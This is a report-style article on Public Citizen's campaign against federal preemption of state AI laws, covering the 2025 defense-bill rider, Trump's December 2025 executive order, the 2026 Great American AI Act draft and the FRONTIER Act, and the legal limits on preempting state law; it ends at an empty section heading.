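# Lisa Gilbert and Public Citizen against federal preemption of state AI laws since late 2025

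## Lisa Gilbert, Public Citizen and the defense bill fight of late 2025

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy organization, is one of many groups that have fought federal preemption of state artificial intelligence (AI) laws since 2025. Preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, or the use of that power to block state laws. Lisa Gilbert has led Public Citizen jointly with Robert Weissman since 2024. In 2025 Republican leaders tried twice to stop states from regulating AI, first by adding a measure to a budget bill and then by adding one to the annual defense bill. Both attempts failed, and on December 11 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws.

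### Public Citizen and Gilbert

Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971, and Gilbert joined it in 2010, according to The Hill's column *Lobbying World*. A profile on the news site Common Dreams, *Public Citizen*, lists 500,000 members and supporters. Gilbert told The Hill that the group had always presented itself as "sort of unapologetically progressive."

She came to Public Citizen from the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, where she worked on government ethics and campaign finance reform, according to her official Public Citizen biography, *Lisa Gilbert*. She directed Congress Watch, the division that lobbies Congress, then became vice president of legislative affairs and, in 2020, executive vice president. Much of her work has been building coalitions. She founded the Declaration for American Democracy, an alliance for voting and ethics legislation, and founded and co-leads Not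 Above the Law, which Public Citizen describes as pressing for accountability for Trump.

Gilbert also runs the Clean Budget Coalition, a group of more than 120 organizations that tries to keep "poison pill" riders out of the federal budget. A rider is a provision attached to a bill on a different subject so that it passes with it. This work is the part of her career closest to the AI fight, because both attempts at preemption in 2025 used riders. But Public Citizen says the coalition works on the budget and does not connect it with the defense bill.

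Public Citizen had been working on state AI laws since well before 2025, and a broad federal ban would have undone some of its own work. It had worked with state legislators on bills about deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) in election campaigns, and by early 2024 such bills had passed in Minnesota, Texas, California, Washington and Michigan (Public Citizen, 2024). It later drafted model laws on intimate deepfakes, chatbots and the use of AI in health coverage decisions.

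### What Congress can do to a state law

Suppose Congress requires every chatbot to remind its users once an hour that it is not a person, and Ohio wants a reminder every half hour. Ohio could require this if the federal rule is a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, but not if it is a ceiling, a national standard that states may not exceed. A moratorium would ban states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, so Ohio could not require any reminders until the moratorium ended, whether or not Congress had written its own rule. Any of these would be a rider if congressional leaders added it to a bill on an unrelated subject, such as warships.

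Floors and ceilings both have a long history in American law. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as a model of a floor because states keep the authority to adopt stronger protections. According to *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress by Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, the Supreme Court has held that a state law can be preempted where it conflicts with Congress's goal of setting a ceiling. The think tank also distinguishes preemption in the strict sense, which replaces state laws with a federal one, from a moratorium, which only pauses state authority and requires no federal standard. In the fights of 2025, hardly anyone kept to that distinction, and people usually used "preemption" for both.

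### The first attempt and the 99–1 vote

The first attempt was Section 43201(c) of the budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The version the House passed in May 2025 would have barred states and localities from enforcing almost any law regulating AI for ten years. J.B. Branch, Public Citizen's Big Tech accountability advocate, attacked it as a "blanket preemption" in the briefing *Stop AI Preemption*. Over several revisions, the sponsors renamed it a "temporary pause," exempted laws of general application, cut the term to five years and made it binding only on states that took new money from BEAD, the federal broadband grant program of about $42 billion, according to Charlie Bullock's essay for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI Federalism* (2025). "This new language fixes nothing," Branch said of the five-year version in Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium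 ‘Revision’* (2025). The opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups, by Public Citizen's count in *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget*. The Senate struck the section on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1.

### The defense bill

Preemption had more support than that margin suggested. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, was among the 99 senators who voted to strip it, as Axios noted in *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). Cruz promised to try again.

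The next chance to pass AI preemption was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called it "the last train leaving the station in 2025" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025). Chris MacKenzie of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither chamber had included preemption in the version it passed. The leaders would have to add it when the two chambers negotiated a common text or offer it as a floor amendment.

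Passage was harder in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, as Lima-Strong explained in *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (2025). A budget reconciliation bill can pass there with a simple majority. Republicans needed seven Democratic votes, by Bullock's count.

Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, made the plan public on November 17. "We're still looking at trying to do that," he told Punchbowl News, in a report reprinted in The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025). The reporters thought it would be "a really big lift," because leaders dislike additions that lose votes for the defense bill. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, answered the same night that the provision was a poison pill and that "we will block it."

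Trump joined in the next day. He wrote on his social network that the country needed one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes," and that it could be written to protect children. He did not insist on using the defense bill: "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," he wrote, as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump warns against AI ‘overregulation’, backs one federal US standard* (2025). People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government, for *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), that Scalise and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, were leading the drive and had New York's and California's emerging rules in mind. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules.

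Nobody outside the negotiations could say what the measure contained. Bullock had no text to analyze when writing on November 24. On December 2, Adams's *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (2025), a report for the conservative Daily Signal, still described the precise language as unknown. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, spoke of a version that "preserves states' rights," and some of the proposals circulating would have replaced the state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. Opponents mostly argued as though the summer's moratorium had come back unchanged. Bullock inferred from how late and how quietly the measure had appeared that it probably resembled the moratorium.

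### The opposition

Opponents organized within days. On November 19, more than 200 organizations sent a letter to the leaders of both chambers and both armed services committees, which Demand Progress published as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). They warned that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that caused foreseeable harm and not be held accountable. The signers included Public Citizen, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Mozilla, the Southern Poverty Law Center and AASA, the school superintendents' association.

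Senators Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren wrote to their Democratic colleagues on November 20. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), the bloc of left-wing House Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose any language in the defense bill that would preempt state AI laws. On November 24, more than 290 state lawmakers from both parties signed their own letter, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*.

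The attorneys general followed on November 25. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists 36 signers, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. They cited laws already in force against sexual deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms, spam calls and voter deception, and asked Congress to work with the states on federal rules instead of imposing a ban. Signers included those from Idaho, Kansas, Mississippi, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana, Scalise's own state.

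Republican officials had been objecting separately. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis called the measure "a subsidy to Big Tech." Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had said in October that it was "crazy" to override states that were protecting children from online exploitation, and Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota preferred to leave state laws alone at least until a national standard existed. Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025) includes both senators' remarks.

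### Public Citizen's part

Public Citizen first answered Scalise in a press release, *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA*. The release's unsigned opening calls the NDAA "wholly distinct from tech regulation" and using it for preemption "highly inappropriate." In the statement that follows, Branch said "Congress should reject this maneuver outright" and asked instead for enforceable national protections "as a regulatory floor." The group also wrote that the measure would take authority from the states "without putting any federal guardrails in place." That fairly described the budget bill's version, but Public Citizen could not have known whether it was true of the new one, because the text was still secret.

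Over the following two weeks, the group mostly supplied material to the campaign. On November 21, according to Public Citizen's list of releases, it published a legal analysis of a leaked draft executive order on state AI laws, a digest of polling on AI regulation and a report that put Big Tech's political spending at $1.1 billion.

On December 2, Public Citizen gathered statements from two Republican and two Democratic state legislators in *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts*. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in the South Carolina House, objected that Congress was considering a moratorium after chatbots had coached children toward suicide. Penelope Tsernoglou, a Michigan Democrat, disputed the industry's complaint that companies cannot keep up with fifty sets of rules. She said the rules she saw across the states were bans on the same few things, such as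 deceiving voters and making sexual images of people without their consent. Her Republican colleague Matthew Bierlein defended two Michigan laws that make creating such images a crime and let victims sue.

### How the measure came out

By then the preemption measure had little chance of passing. Everett reported on December 1, in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (2025), that congressional leaders would not let a dispute over AI sink the defense bill. Thune said the next day that "both sides are kind of dug in," and within hours Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. He added that the leadership was still looking at other places. The compromise text that negotiators published on December 7 contained no moratorium, StateScoop reported in *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*. The Senate gave the bill final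 approval on December 17, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

It is hard to say how much of this was the advocates' doing. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, claimed in MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* that the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back." His organization had a stronger claim to credit than most because it had helped assemble the summer's coalitions. News reports emphasized opposition within Congress, where Sacks pushed the language "despite resistance from lawmakers on the defense committees in both chambers," according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The measure also needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Republicans were split, so it might well have failed without any letters. The letters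 probably did make it harder for wavering Republicans to give way, especially the one from the attorneys general, since so many of its signers came from Republican states. Public Citizen was an active member of the opposition, but nothing in the sequence of events singles it out as the cause. Its release quoting the four legislators is dated the same day Scalise backed away.

Trump announced on December 8 that he would sign a "ONE RULE" executive order instead. Two days later, Branch argued against preempting state AI laws in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, *From Principles to Policy* (2025). Trump issued the order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence," on December 11.

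Weissman spoke for Public Citizen on the order, and Branch spoke for it on the defense bill. When the first reports of the order appeared in November, Weissman called Trump the industry's "well-paid waterboy" in *Expected Trump AI Executive Order Does the Bidding of Big Tech*. After Trump signed it, Weissman called the order "a disgraceful invitation to reckless behavior" in *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish*. No public statement by Gilbert about either the NDAA measure or the order has come to light, though she has commented on a super PAC. As co-president, she shares responsibility for the position that Branch and Weissman set out.

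## The arguments for one national rule and for state authority

In late 2025, the text of the defense bill measure was still secret, so both sides argued about preemption in general. They made the same arguments in 2026, when Congress had texts to consider. Supporters of preemption want one national rule because they think fifty state rules would burden companies, especially startups. Public Citizen wants states to keep their laws and remain free to go further than any federal law.

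### The case for one national rule

David Sacks, the White House adviser who led the drive for preemption, made the case most fully in December 2025. "You have fifty different states running in fifty different directions," he told Bloomberg the day after Trump signed that month's order, in an interview that Insurance Journal reprinted. He said small companies and startups would find it hard to comply. A company like Google can spread its legal costs over far more customers than a startup can.

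Sacks had given a constitutional reason earlier that week, in a post on X quoted by the conservative site MRC Free Speech America. He argued that developing a model in one state, training it in a second, running it in a third and delivering it over national telecommunications networks is "clearly interstate commerce," which the Constitution gives the federal government power to regulate. He added that the states' rules were often contradictory and that the United States would not beat China with "a confusing patchwork of regulation." The commerce argument shows that Congress may write a national rule, which Public Citizen does not dispute, but it does not settle how strict the rule should be or whether states may add to it.

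The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that wants one national rule, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Sacks likewise wrote that states had proposed more than a thousand bills. Companies have to obey only the bills that pass, about one in nine in 2025. Still, 131 new laws in a year is a lot to track, and the CCIA has not been able to stop them one at a time. In May 2026 it asked Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut to veto a broad AI bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment," but Lamont signed it.

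Some companies have made a narrower request than a moratorium, and meeting it would require a federal rule. They wanted the federal government to take the lead on transparency rules so that they could follow one guideline instead of separate ones in California, New York and Colorado, Bloomberg Government reported in *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill*.

Sacks also promised that states could keep regulating child safety. Utah's proposed AI Transparency Act soon tested that promise. Part of it would have required large developers of the most advanced, or "frontier," models to publish a child protection plan if they ran certain chatbots. A Utah House committee approved the bill unanimously, but it had not reached a final House vote by mid-February 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). By then, the White House was directly pressuring Republican allies in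 Utah and Florida, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Opposing the Utah bill did not strictly break the promise, because the bill covered more than children. But legislators often put child safety rules into broader AI bills, where the promise seems to offer them little protection.

### Public Citizen's case for the states

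J.B. Branch has made most of Public Citizen's argument. The 2026 op-ed *AI needs rules* compared AI to automobile safety and labor law, where states often moved before Congress because they were "closer to the public, faster to respond" and better placed to try out safeguards. Most of the harms it lists are ones people report locally: fraud against older people, sexual images of girls made without their consent, and software that rejects job applicants without explanation.

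State lawmakers had made much the same argument in statements Public Citizen collected in December 2025. Liz Larson, the Democratic minority leader in the South Dakota Senate, said that states are "first in line to innovate or respond," and feared that a moratorium would move decisions to Washington, largely out of public view. Brandon Guffey, the South Carolina Republican, objected that "government works best closest to the people," an argument his party has used for decades.

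Branch used that principle against the Republicans in Congress. In the December 2025 testimony, Branch called it "a direct assault on federalism" to strip away laws that communities had debated, passed with bipartisan votes and begun to enforce. Sacks's commerce argument is the obvious reply, since someone can believe in states' rights and still think Congress should regulate trade across state lines. That argument works better for rules on how a company trains a model than for Michigan's law against sexual deepfakes, which punishes one person for harming another, as state laws have always done.

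Branch also told the committee that Republicans wanted to replace working safeguards "with a vacuum." Branch compared this to social media, where Congress had trusted the companies for two decades while the harm to children grew. The "vacuum" claim was true of the budget bill's moratorium, but it fits some of the later bills much less well.

Public Citizen and Sacks both want a national law, but they disagree over whether states should be allowed to exceed it. Branch asked the committee for "a strong federal floor of protection" that states could build on.

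Under a federal floor, companies would still have to follow any stricter state laws, so they would get only part of the relief they want. A federal ceiling would give them one rule, but it would also stop states from going beyond what Congress had agreed on, and Congress might take years to amend the law after a new kind of harm appeared. AI products change quickly, and Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a general privacy law, so a ceiling is probably the greater risk for consumers. The case for a ceiling is stronger where the rules concern a handful of developers whose models are the same in every state.

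Public Citizen has itself relied on state law. In November 2026, it joined other nonprofits in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. The suit seeks to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

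### Do companies need fifty systems?

In response to the patchwork argument, Branch says that large companies build one product that meets the strictest major state's standard, often California's, and sell it everywhere instead of building fifty versions. According to Branch, many firms did this after California passed its Consumer Privacy Act.

This is a good answer to the claim that compliance is impossible, but a weaker one to the complaint about startups, because Branch's examples are Nvidia, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which have large legal departments. It also assumes that state laws differ only in how strict they are. If one state required a disclosure every hour and another every half hour, a company could satisfy both by disclosing every half hour, but no single product could satisfy two states if one required what the other forbade. Sacks said such contradictions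 already existed, and named laws in California, Colorado and Illinois against algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that treat protected groups worse. But those three states had the same aim. Conflict is more likely with Republican states that want to stop AI companies from discriminating against conservatives.

Sacks and Branch both see California as influential beyond its borders. Sacks warned conservatives that red states' laws would achieve little while "Blue States like California have the most market power." If Branch is right that companies adopt California's rules nationally, then California's legislature is in effect writing rules for Texans, who cannot vote for its members. Branch treats this as ordinary business practice, while Sacks sees it as a reason for Congress to decide. A federal floor would not remove this objection, since California could still set stricter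 rules, and Public Citizen has not really answered the objection.

### Evidence on innovation

Robert Weissman has said there is "zero evidence" that state rules impede innovation. Branch says, a little more cautiously, that there is "no serious evidence," and cites booming investment, data center construction and record-high company valuations. These figures make it hard to believe that state laws have severely damaged the industry, but they don't show whether it would have grown faster without those laws. They also describe the richest companies, while Sacks's complaint was mainly about small ones.

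The best-known estimate in favor of preemption assumes that state laws slow AI adoption, so it cannot be evidence that they do. In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Roughly $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the total depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

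A better test would track startups' legal costs, or the investment they attract, before and after a state passes an AI law, and compare the changes with those at startups elsewhere. Neither Branch nor Wagener offers such a comparison. It would be difficult to do well because, if companies apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, a California law also affects the firms in the comparison group. Weissman is right that preemption's supporters have not demonstrated the harm, but he overstates his case if he means that there is none, especially for small companies.

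### What the polls asked

Public Citizen often says that the public is on its side, and the public clearly does support regulation in general. Branch cited a 2025 Gallup poll in which 97 percent of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations, and a 2023 poll in which 82 percent of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

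Neither result shows which government respondents want to write the rules. Someone who wants Congress to override the states with one national standard could belong to both majorities. The polls are evidence against a moratorium that blocks state laws without replacing them, since that would leave companies closer to regulating themselves. They are much weaker evidence against a federal ceiling with strict requirements.

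The 2026 op-ed comes closer to the question. In it, Branch wrote that more than 80 percent of Americans do not want Washington to override the states' AI laws, particularly ones that protect children. But the op-ed does not name the pollster or give the poll's wording. The wording matters a great deal because people asked about blocking protections for children will mostly say no, but they might answer differently if asked whether AI companies should follow one national law or fifty state ones.

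### The 2026 framework and the June draft

The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The framework was a set of recommendations and did not override any state law by itself. The same day, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

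Writing preemption into a statute proved awkward because bills that could attract votes also regulated companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed to preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and most state laws on digital replicas of people. But her bill contained so many new duties that Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* found a gap between its deregulatory purpose and its content. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved.

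The most serious attempt at a national rule came on June 4, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with two more members of each party. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the sponsors expected it to preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the bill did not distinguish federalizing those laws from preempting them.

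In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

The sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, defended the draft with a version of Sacks's interstate argument. In a Bloomberg Law op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50." Sacks had used this point to argue that companies needed relief, and the sponsors also used it to argue that people everywhere needed the same protection.

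Branch called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). The statement's main objections were that the draft did nothing about discrimination in housing and employment, consumer fraud, AI companions or deepfakes, and that it took power from the states in exchange for federal testing and oversight that did not yet exist. Branch doubted that a divided Congress would ever provide them.

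The first objection conflates what the draft left out with what it would have removed. A state law against using AI to discriminate in hiring, or against making sexual deepfakes, regulates use, and the draft expressly spared such laws. Other laws would have been harder to classify. A rule that chatbot companies must train their models not to encourage suicide could count as regulating either development or deployment, and a company would have had every reason to argue for development. On the second objection, some of the federal oversight still had to be built, but the text included daily fines and a duty to publish risk plans, so the draft no longer left a regulatory vacuum. Nor did the whole industry welcome the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) counted groups representing the industry among the opponents, along with civil society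 and labor.

The broader complaint, that the draft would cap state regulation, was sounder. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft took the existing floor of state law and turned it "into a federal ceiling." For three years, no state could have required more of developers, no matter how the models changed. State lawmakers were again "on edge," Route Fifty reported in *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

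More than 130 organizations, including Public Citizen, Common Cause and the service workers' union SEIU, then signed a letter organized by Demand Progress asking congressional leaders to reject the draft. "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it," they wrote, as quoted in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). They went further than Branch's testimony by saying Congress should not remove any state law until it offers far stronger protection in the same area, a condition that few bills able to win Republican votes would meet.

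### From a ceiling to a floor

The sponsors made a concession on July 23 by introducing a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. The bill preserves generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, and laws protecting minors. California's law on training data would apparently survive, since it does not deal with catastrophic risk.

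The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is stronger than anything the White House had asked for. The largest developers would need continuing assessment by licensed outside organizations, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, praised the bill for focusing regulation "only on the handful of companies" at the frontier and leaving startups alone. That focus is sensible, but it weakens the argument that preemption is mainly for startups. Very few startups train models that large, and the bill would not spare them from state laws on the use of AI.

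In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the bill better than the draft but objected that it still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of an updated version that calls for "floor preemption," which would override state laws weaker than the federal one and keep those that are more protective. Branch had asked the House committee for something similar eleven months earlier.

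How close depends on wording that has not been made public. Trahan's office said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective." If a state required more frequent audits but accepted less detailed reports, a company could argue in court that the federal law was more protective. Industry may also lose interest in a bill that leaves much of the current patchwork of state laws in place.

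No general preemption statute had passed by early December 2026. Senators sought to add a different AI provision to the next defense bill, an antitrust exemption that Gold described in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), and no attempt to add preemption to that bill has come to light. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, but it cannot override state laws because its commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

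If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That makes a return of the 2025 moratorium unlikely and a federal floor more plausible, though Trump could veto a floor and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate.

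## Whether an executive order can override state AI laws

An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Under the Constitution, state law yields to the Constitution itself, treaties, federal statutes and regulations that agencies issue under those statutes. An executive order mostly instructs the executive branch. A president can tell government lawyers to sue a state or an agency to attach conditions to a grant, but the state law stays in force unless a court blocks it, valid federal law preempts it, or the state repeals it or stops enforcing it.

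Trump's December 2025 order works through such instructions. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, cites no statute that lets a president preempt state AI laws. In it, Trump wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard, and that until then it should "check the most onerous and excessive laws."

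### The order's instruments

Section 3 of the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy of minimal regulation. The attorney general created it in a Justice Department memo of January 9, 2026. Its lawyers may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. The department could already make these arguments before the order. A judge has to decide them under the Constitution and existing statutes, and can't strike down a law just because it conflicts with the president's policy.

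Section 4 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list itself would have no legal force, but the order's broadband penalty applies to states whose laws are on it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does not have to act until 90 days after it is published. No published list has been found.

The funding conditions could hurt a state most directly. Section 5 required the Commerce Department to make states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" money, which is broadband funding for things other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could make discretionary grants depend on a state's AI laws. Under such a condition, a state that already had such a law would sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

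These conditions rely on Congress's power to spend money, and an agency needs authority from Congress to impose them. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court held that conditions on grants to states must be clear and must relate to the purpose of the grant. The administration seems to have expected the objection that these conditions are unrelated, because the order also required the Commerce Department to explain how "a fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens broadband projects. The connection looks thin, since a law about AI in hiring, for example, does not prevent anyone from building a broadband network.

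Section 7 relies on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement explaining when that ban preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs." For example, a state might require a lender to adjust a model that rates one racial group as riskier borrowers. On the administration's theory, the adjustment could make the results false, and the state would be forcing the lender to deceive people. But a lender that openly adjusted its model would not obviously be deceiving anyone. The policy statement would also be only the FTC's opinion, and a court would interpret the Act for itself.

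Under Section 6, the FCC must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A valid FCC regulation could preempt those laws without a new statute, which makes this potentially the most powerful part of the order. But the regulation would be valid only if Congress has given the FCC authority over AI developers, and the order identifies no such authority. Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* made the same criticism of the draft on November 21, 2025.

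Section 8 asked two White House advisers to write a proposal for Congress, which could pass or ignore it. The section exempts some state laws from the proposal, including those on child safety, data center infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. The exemptions apply only to the proposal, so the AI Litigation Task Force may still challenge a child safety law, and the Commerce Department may still list one.

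The draft order leaked on November 19, three weeks before Trump signed the final version. According to the law firm Mintz's *Federal Preemption in AI Governance* (2025), the draft named two state laws as problems: Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and California's SB 53, which makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The signed order names only Colorado's. Leaving out SB 53 gives California no legal protection, since Section 4 still tells the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, found the two versions "virtually identical" in substance.

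### Weissman's two statements

In his first statement for Public Citizen on the expected order, Robert Weissman did not discuss whether the president had the power to issue it. He listed harms from AI, including suicides and wrongful denials of health care, and called it "almost unfathomable" that the government would block state rules without "meaningful federal standards in place." In the same release, J.B. Branch called the plan a "circumvention of our democracy" because the Senate had already rejected a moratorium.

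Public Citizen concluded in a legal analysis two days later that the draft "does not directly preempt or invalidate any state AI law." The group expected states to sue if agencies attached AI conditions to grants or if the FCC tried to preempt state disclosure laws. It did not think anyone could challenge the policy statements or the proposal to Congress, and it doubted that anyone could challenge the Commerce Department's list.

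Weissman was more confident in his December 11 statement on the signed order. "The President cannot unilaterally preempt state law," he said, calling the order "mostly bluster" and urging states to keep legislating. Public Citizen expected opponents to challenge the order in court and defeat it. In the unsigned opening of the same release, however, Public Citizen warned that the order "threatens to nullify dozens of laws."

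Other lawyers supported Weissman on the main point. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* predicted "significant implementation challenges and legal hurdles" even if Trump signed it. A commentary in the National Law Review pointed out that OpenAI had asked the government for nationwide preemption and, in a footnote to the same recommendations, acknowledged that the only lawful way to get it is through Congress.

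The prediction that the order would be defeated in court was weaker. Public Citizen's own analysis had described much of the draft as instructions that nobody could challenge until an agency acted on them, and the signed text adds that agencies must follow "applicable law." A judge asked to strike down the order would find little in it that changes anyone's rights. No ruling on the order itself is known, and the court cases of 2026 have been about particular state laws.

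### Would the commerce argument work against Colorado?

Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit is called the dormant commerce clause. A state generally may not favor its own businesses over those from elsewhere. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), even a law that treats both alike can fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In September 2025, Andreessen Horowitz had proposed using the clause against state AI laws, and the news site Transformer's *Here’s the draft Trump executive order on AI* found the draft order's wording very close to the firm's.

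The law Colorado passed in 2024 required developers and users of AI for sensitive decisions, such as mortgage lending and hiring, to disclose certain information and guard against discrimination. It applied equally to companies in Denver and San Francisco, so the administration could not easily claim that Colorado favored its own businesses.

The administration's best argument is that one state's AI law can burden business in other states. If Colorado's rules lead a developer to change its model, the developer must either give an employer in Ohio the changed version too or build a second version. A judge could accept this argument without giving the executive order any legal weight.

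The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Most of the farmers who would have to change their barns were in other states, but the Court refused to hold that large effects outside a state are enough to invalidate its law. The administration could reply that farmers can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, whereas a second version of a large AI model might cost far more. It would then have to prove that cost, and supporters of preemption have produced little evidence of it. Colorado could also point to a strong local interest in whether its residents get loans and jobs.

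SB 53 would probably survive the commerce argument more easily, because a company can publish one safety framework for the whole country without changing its model. The First Amendment is the greater danger, because the law compels companies to speak. A related case favors California so far. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the state's law on training data, and a federal district court refused to block it. By July 2026, the state was asking the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

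### The Justice Department in court

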